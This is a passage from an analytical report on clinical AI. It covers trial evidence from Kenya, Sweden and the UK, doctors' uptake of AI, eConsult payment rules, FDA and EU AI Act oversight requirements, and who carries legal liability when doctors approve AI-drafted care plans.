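Deaths and hospital stays matter more, but they are rarer. In the trial's analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went into hospital. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. At the trial's pace, Penda's clinics would need more than three years to enrol them. After discussion, the trial ended at its planned size. The tool's model, GPT-4o, was already old when the results came out.

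A cheaper option is to study patients for whom something measurable is likely to change. Researchers could measure blood pressure in everyone taking amlodipine, for instance, so every patient would provide useful data, whereas 98 in 100 patients in the Penda trial didn't have a failure. But the result of a blood pressure study would apply only to blood pressure, and the appeal of a language model is that it can help with almost anything.

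### Mammograms in Sweden

A much larger trial, in breast screening, gave AI a narrower role. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard method or to one in which an AI system set the number of readers. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

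| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These tend to be aggressive, and the screening may have missed them. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. As in Kenya, even this very large trial can't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, because fewer than 2 women in 1,000 had one.

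Yet the Swedish trial succeeded and the Kenyan one didn't, because they had different goals. Gommers and colleagues needed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and they had set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, just within that limit. That is enough when the new method also cuts radiologists' reading by nearly half. AI Consult saved no time (the median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups), so the case for using it depends on making patients healthier.

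The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening finds, so it goes up if radiologists find more, even if just as many are diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers). The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may have spared some women harsher treatment or saved their lives. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with either possibility.

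The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging. However, the researchers present these counts as descriptive, and the trial wasn't designed to test them. Nobody will know for many years whether using AI affects deaths from breast cancer.

| | AI Consult in Kenya | AI-supported screening in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
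| Quality of decisions | Better diagnoses and plans, judged from notes | More cancers found, with the same specificity |
| What happened to patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | Cancers between screenings, over about two years |
| Result (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Ratio of rates 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| What the trial was designed to show | Half as many failures | No more than 20% worse |
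| Clinicians' time | Unchanged | 44% less reading |

The Swedish system also had an advantage that has little to do with accuracy. When it assigned an image to one radiologist, the second never saw it. Nobody had to agree for that decision to take effect, so it couldn't be neglected in the way that weakened AI Consult. Finding a cancer also starts a well-organised series of tests and treatment, while a better note in a busy clinic may lead to no further action.

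Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* quotes an outside expert who welcomes the reduced workload but notes that the trial took place only in Sweden. Countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram could not reduce workload by cutting second readings.

### Other trials with patients

The closest parallel to the Kenyan result in a rich country is a British trial of a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised whole family practices. According to Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, 96 practices received the stethoscopes and training and 109 carried on as usual, with 1.55 million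 adult patients in total. The practices with AI stethoscopes did not find significantly more heart failure than the others.

A comparison between whole practices found no clear difference from using AI-enabled stethoscopes. According to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the main reason was that many doctors didn't use the device consistently. Where they did use it, they found heart disease faster and more often, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks because doctors chose whom to examine. For example, a doctor is likely to try the new stethoscope on a patient with newly swollen ankles, who is more likely than most to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The comparison between whole practices is the fair one because it doesn't depend on which patients doctors chose to examine with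 the device.

Some hospital trials have had better results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one in which an AI read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and warned the doctor when a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. Mainly the patients the AI had classed as high risk benefited, as one would expect if the warnings caused the reduction. The trial could detect a difference in large part because deaths were about ten times as common as deaths and hospital stays combined were at Penda. It was the only randomised trial in the review with a reduction in deaths as its main result.

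Another review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found mixed results, which were better where the AI was part of ordinary work rather than a passive alert. In its most striking example, a study by Dean and colleagues of 6,848 American patients with pneumonia, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. An effect that large from advice alone would be surprising, and the result needs to be replicated. Many trials still don't measure health at all. The trial of PreA by Tao and colleagues, for instance, mainly measured how long consultations took and what people thought of them. Trials of older decision support found smaller gains in clinical targets than in recommended care.

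Weak study designs can exaggerate the benefits. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software raised an alert for 2,906 patients on hospital wards. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the rest. The staff's response determined which group a patient was in, and this may explain some of the difference. Staff may have gone first to the patients they could help most. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, could also have been counted in the comparison group, raising its cardiac arrest rate.

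A trial called VITAL-MD should provide better evidence about alerts of this kind. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every group of wards or hospitals starts without the software and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. The main outcome is cardiac arrest in hospital, and the analysis includes every patient, whether or not staff respond to the alert.

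## Who uses these services, who pays and who answers for mistakes

Many British doctors in the stethoscope trial didn't use the device consistently, and officers in Kenya ignored much of AI Consult's sound advice. Whether clinicians use a service depends partly on whether anyone pays for their time and on who takes the blame if a patient comes to harm.

### What doctors use AI for

The most detailed recent figures on American doctors' use of AI are self-reported. They come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered between 15 January and 2 February. Of these, 72% said they used at least one AI tool, up from 48% in 2024. The summary's figure of over 80% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

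| Physicians who use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

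Most of this use is reading and writing. The share of doctors using AI as decision support is 17%, or at least 39% if research summaries are included, since those can change a decision too. Doctors interested in AI were also probably more likely to answer the survey. Another survey, by Doximity, a networking company for doctors, has a higher headline figure of 94%, which includes doctors who are interested in AI but don't use it.

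### How common written advice and AI interviews are

England keeps national records of written advice. *General Practitioners* (Kinnock, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, reports nearly 16 million referrals between April and December 2025. In the same months, over 1.2 million requests for advice, 45.9% of the total, ended without a referral. That implies about 2.6 million requests, or one for every six referrals. This rate is somewhat lower than the rate for internal medicine in the Maastricht study but far higher than the rate for surgery.

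The Shelford Group's *Outpatient Transformation*, a page from an association of ten large hospital trusts, gives a much lower English diversion rate of 27.6% for June 2026. The two rates aren't comparable, because this one includes advice that specialists send back after a family doctor has made a referral. Most of the service is now advice of this kind. According to the RCP's *Senior doctors could face rising demand under planned care advice reforms*, specialists received 1.1 million requests of all kinds in February 2026, only 305,000 of them before a referral.

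Live telemedicine has settled at a modest level in the United States. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization* found that its share of visits under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, fell from 41.0% in April 2020 to between 5.7% and 7.0% in 2023 and 2024.

Several large American health systems offer an AI interview followed by care from a clinician. In July 2026 Novant Health, which has 21 hospitals in the Carolinas, announced that it would use K Health's system for virtual primary care. According to *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026), the program asks about symptoms, compares the answers with the patient's record, and sends the doctor a summary before the video call. It could therefore find the amlodipine patient's recent change of dose without relying on her memory. The article credits K Health with over 4 million visits, at systems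 including Mayo Clinic and Mass General Brigham. It doesn't give the number that began with an AI interview, and at Novant the doctor still talks to the patient. Nobody seems to publish a count of patients for whom a doctor only gives approval afterwards, without talking to them.

Patients increasingly make first contact with their doctor in writing. Healthcare Management's *Millions more using online GP consultation requests* reports that people in England sent their family doctors 6.5 million online requests in September 2025, up from 4.4 million a year earlier. Practices held 20.1 million in-person appointments in September 2025.

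The number of patients who ask a chatbot before seeing a doctor is harder to establish. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. The figure comes from the company that sells the product and doesn't show how many of those people then saw a doctor. Doctors don't know either. In the AMA survey, 30% thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

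About 68% of the same doctors wanted patients to use AI, at least sometimes, for questions about medicines and side effects, but only 40% did for interpreting new symptoms before a visit. The amlodipine patient's question involves both a possible side effect and a new symptom. If she asks whether her tablets can cause swollen ankles, a chatbot can correctly tell her that they can, and she may never mention the swelling to anyone who would consider a heart problem.

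### What makes clinicians use a service

Doctors in the AMA survey most often wanted assurance that a tool was safe and effective (88%) and would keep data private (86%). They also wanted it to work inside their record system and be covered by their malpractice insurance. Recommendations from colleagues mattered less. These are stated preferences, however, and Penda's experience suggests that colleagues may matter more than doctors think. Coaching by respected peers was part of the campaign there that halved the share of visits left in red.

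A quarter of the doctors had received no training, and only 11% of those who had received some said it was "a lot".

For eConsults, the main obstacle is the time it takes to write a good question and attach the evidence. Colorado's Medicaid programme has tried to address this by connecting the service to doctors' record systems, running training that counts towards their professional education, and funding incentives for practices, according to HCPF's *eConsult Annual Report FY25*. In England, HSSIB recommends similar connections between systems, along with standard templates. It also heard about replies that were too general to act on or that a consultant later revised, and a family doctor who gets a few of these has good reason to refer the next patient instead.

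The type of problem also limits use. The Nuffield Trust found that requests grew mostly in specialties that already used written advice heavily, such as dermatology and neurology. Requests have grown little in orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat medicine, which account for a fifth of England's waiting list. This may be because many of these patients need an operation or a physical examination, which written advice can't replace.

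Trust in AI falls sharply when it comes to making decisions. In a survey by Sermo, a social network for doctors, 99% of respondents said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, EMARKETER reports. None wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight.

### How doctors get paid for an eConsult

Medicare pays for each service by multiplying its assigned number of units by a dollar amount, which is $33.40 for most doctors in 2026. A specialist's written eConsult is worth 1.06 units, or $35.40, according to the AASM's *2025 2026 Telemedicine Payment and RVU Comparison* (2025). The doctor who requests the eConsult gets 1.11 units, or $37.07.

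| Service | Clinician's time | Medicare payment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's written reply | 5 minutes or more | $35.40 |
| Specialist's spoken and written reply | 5–10 minutes | $19.04 |
| | 11–20 minutes | $38.08 |
| | 31 minutes or more | $76.15 |
| Asking for the specialist's advice | Over 15 minutes | $37.07 |
| Answering a patient online | 5–10 minutes over a week | $15.70 |
| | 21 minutes or more over a week | $48.77 |

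The specialist earns the same for a written reply whether it takes five minutes or 25, which rewards quick answers. A brief telephone call with a written report pays about half as much, so specialists also have a financial reason to write rather than call.

The asking doctor is paid slightly more than the specialist, but on stricter terms. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, she must spend at least 16 minutes preparing the question or communicating with the specialist, and can claim only once in 14 days. If she types a clear question about the swollen ankles in five minutes, she cannot claim the payment.

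Medicare has paid both doctors for an eConsult since 2019, and the federal government has encouraged state Medicaid programmes to do the same since January 2023, according to the AAMC's *eConsult Payment Policy*. Since 2025 practices have also been able to claim a combined payment for managing a patient's primary care. That payment already covers asking for advice, so a practice that claims it can't also claim separately for an eConsult request. CodingIntel's *CMS recognizes and pays for six codes for interprofessional consults* notes that the patient must consent to an eConsult. One reason is that Medicare patients normally owe 20% of the bill, up to about $14, for a conversation they don't hear.

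In April 2025 England began paying GP practices £20 each time they asked a specialist for advice before making a referral, but it dropped the fee after a year. The government hoped for 4 million requests in that year, with 2 million ending without a referral. Pulse counted about 2.6 million requests by the end of December, of which about 1.1 million had ended without a referral.

It is unclear whether the fee had any effect. Pulse's *GP advice and guidance requests up nearly a quarter since payment introduced* reports that requests had risen 23.1% by October. But they had been growing for years, and the Nuffield Trust saw no sign that the fee had sped up that growth. The share that ended without a referral fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, as one would expect if practices had begun claiming for questions they would never have turned into referrals. The fee had cost about £43.5 million by the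 end of November.

NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* moved the money into practices' core funding in April 2026. SSLMCs' *A&G retired*, a notice from local doctors' committees, puts the new funding at £1.28 per registered patient. A practice with 10,000 patients gets £12,800 a year whether it sends 100 requests or 2,000. At the old fee, it would have had to send 640 requests to earn that much. The practice no longer has a reason to ask needless questions, but it also earns nothing extra for carrying out the advice.

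Payment for the specialist's side is less clear. When the fee began, NHS England planned to fund both sides by splitting the existing payment for hospital care, but Pulse's *Contract details new enhanced service to fund advice and guidance* reported that NHS England hadn't said how much hospitals would get for answering. The RCP, which represents hospital physicians, is still asking for protected time in senior doctors' schedules. Without it, specialists have to answer a growing number of requests around their clinics.

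### Paying a doctor to check an AI's work

The AASM list of telemedicine services has no payment specifically for a doctor's review of an AI's interview. The closest payment is for answering an established patient online, which requires at least five minutes of the clinician's own time. A careful check of the amlodipine case might take two or three minutes, so the doctor earns nothing for it unless the patient writes again that week. If she sees the patient by video instead, she can bill for a visit.

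Payment by the minute therefore discourages delayed approval, because the better the AI performs, the less the doctor can charge. A hospital paid a fixed sum per patient has the opposite incentive, because it keeps whatever it saves. It may be tempted to give each doctor too many cases to check.

Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code for at least one service that software performs alone, an eye screening in which the computer gives the result. The code covers a single, well-defined test, which is much easier to price than a conversation about a patient's symptoms.

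### When American decision support escapes device rules

A company that sells a medical device in the United States may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. A 2016 law takes some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text of 29 January, the software must meet four conditions:

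- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated readings from a sensor.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

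Applied to the amlodipine patient, the conditions produce results like these:

| What the software does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the doctor about amlodipine with simvastatin | Not a device | Drug-interaction warnings are among the FDA's examples |
| Answers the doctor's typed question and shows its sources | Not a device | She can check the basis |
| Judges a photograph of the ankles | Device | It analyses an image |
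| Predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Tells the patient to halve her dose | Device | It advises a patient |

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the developer explain who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it was built on, and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient. For the patient with swollen ankles, a good screen would show that nobody has recorded whether the patient is breathless.

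The FDA doesn't think this condition can be met in an emergency, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything, and it warns that time pressure makes automation bias worse. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples all concern the urgency of the patient's illness. A doctor with 72 seconds for each of 50 routine drafts has no more time to check the basis than a doctor in an emergency room, yet her software could still be exempt.

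The 2026 guidance also relaxed a rule that, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, required exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Drug-caused swelling has several reasonable treatments, so a program that recommended only reducing the dose would probably not qualify.

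The developer of a delayed-approval system like g-AMIE could argue that it is exempt because a doctor approves its recommendations, since many of the FDA's examples are drafts that a professional should review, revise and finalise. If the argument succeeds, adding a doctor's approval removes the need for the FDA to check the software at all. Protection would then depend on the doctor's review, but the law requires only that the software be intended to make that review possible, even if reviewers don't catch its errors.

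### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union regulates much more of this software. Its device rules usually require an outside body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and this requirement makes the software "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve each medical decision in advance. Oversight has to match the risk, so for a low-risk task it could be enough to monitor a system that acts alone.

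These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. A program that advises on amlodipine would usually fall under the later date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, so the duties may take a different form.

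Data protection law already limits decisions that a computer makes alone, if they significantly affect a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated for a bank by a separate company is itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This suggests that delayed approval doesn't make a decision human if the person approving it nearly always goes along with the computer. However, the case was about credit, and a court might treat medicine differently.

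### Liability for three mistakes

Courts have decided very few cases about advice from AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws largely on lawsuits over ordinary software. The discussion below therefore describes how existing law would probably apply.

In both the United States and England, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the care fell below an acceptable standard, and that this caused the harm. The standard is roughly what a competent clinician would have done. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports (*Bolam*, 1957), provided it stands up to logical analysis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

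Suppose the draft wrongly attributes the swollen ankles to the drug, the doctor lowers the dose, and the patient turns out to have heart failure. The doctor can't defend herself just by saying that the computer recommended it. She is probably liable if the transcript included "a bit puffed on the stairs" and a competent doctor would have asked about that, but she may not be if the patient said nothing to suggest heart failure. The developer will argue that it designed the software for a doctor to check. That feature, which also kept the software out of FDA regulation, helps shift the blame to her.

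A clinician who wrongly rejects correct advice is not negligent if a competent doctor could have made the same decision. But the software keeps a record of its warning, which makes the decision look worse afterwards. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge an invented case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About half sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had caught it. If real jurors think this way, a doctor can protect herself by agreeing with the computer, which makes her a worse reviewer of its advice. Writing down a reason for each override should also help protect her.

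A doctor might one day be liable for not consulting a computer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other owners supplied them. Courts usually give more weight to custom when they judge doctors, so doctors would probably not face this liability until consulting AI became normal practice.

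The third mistake is approving a case too quickly. A doctor who signs a plan takes responsibility for it. Signing quickly isn't negligent in itself, but the software will have recorded that she had the plan open for 40 seconds, which makes it hard to claim that she read the transcript. Her employer may also be liable, both for her negligence and for its own. American courts have held hospitals responsible for failing to supervise care since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), and a quota that leaves doctors no time to read would be strong evidence of such a failure. Utah's waiver doesn't protect doctors from negligence lawsuits.

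Specialists who never see the patient can be liable too. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner in Minnesota telephoned a hospital doctor about admitting a woman with an infection. She was not admitted and died three days later. The state's supreme court ruled that the doctor could owe the woman a duty of care even though she had never been his patient, because it was foreseeable that she would be harmed if he was careless. The court distinguished the call from informal advice between colleagues because the doctor controlled access to the hospital. An English specialist who answers a referral with advice instead of an appointment has similar control.

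Patients can also suffer when nobody is clearly responsible. HSSIB describes a man with epilepsy whose family doctor asked a neurologist for advice after repeated seizures. After a month without a reply, the doctor made an urgent referral. It went unanswered for over six weeks, and the man died after a seizure at home. The coroner mentioned the delayed responses among several factors. NHS England's *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, a letter from April 2026, now promises a reply from a named consultant within five working days. It also makes the hospital responsible for arranging and acting on any tests its specialist wants as part of the hospital's assessment.

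Developers have mostly answered for their software outside negligence suits. In 2020 the health records company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle US investigations, after admitting that it took money from an opioid maker to design alerts encouraging doctors to prescribe opioids. Doctors reading the alerts could not have known who had paid for them. In the EU, new liability rules treat software as a product and make it easier for injured people to prove a defect. The rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

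### Does the doctor's signature protect the patient or the company?

The best-known term in the case against nominal reviewers is "moral crumple zone", from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued from accidents in aviation and nuclear power that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

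A doctor who approves an AI's plans could easily end up in this position. She didn't choose the questions the AI asked, and she may not have chosen how many cases she reviews in an hour. The US insurer Cigna is an extreme case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that its doctors had signed 300,000 refusals of payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program had flagged the claims. Cigna disputed the account. These decisions were about payment, not treatment, but the signatures weren't the result of medical review.

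Supporters of a named reviewer reply that patients need someone who can be held to account. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong reason not to approve a plan she hasn't read, whereas a company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business. The patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation. Doctors seem less sure that the current rules are clear enough. When the AMA asked them which regulatory changes would make them trust AI more, clear rules on liability came first.

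The reply is convincing only if the doctor has real control, meaning she can see the transcript, contact the patient, take the time she needs and reject a plan without being penalised. If an employer leaves her too little time to read each case, it should bear most of the liability for what she misses, because it decided how much time she had. A company can also be accountable without having a doctor approve every case. IDx, the company behind the first autonomous eye test, took out malpractice insurance for its software's mistakes, so a patient with a missed diagnosis can claim against the company even though no doctor looked at the images.
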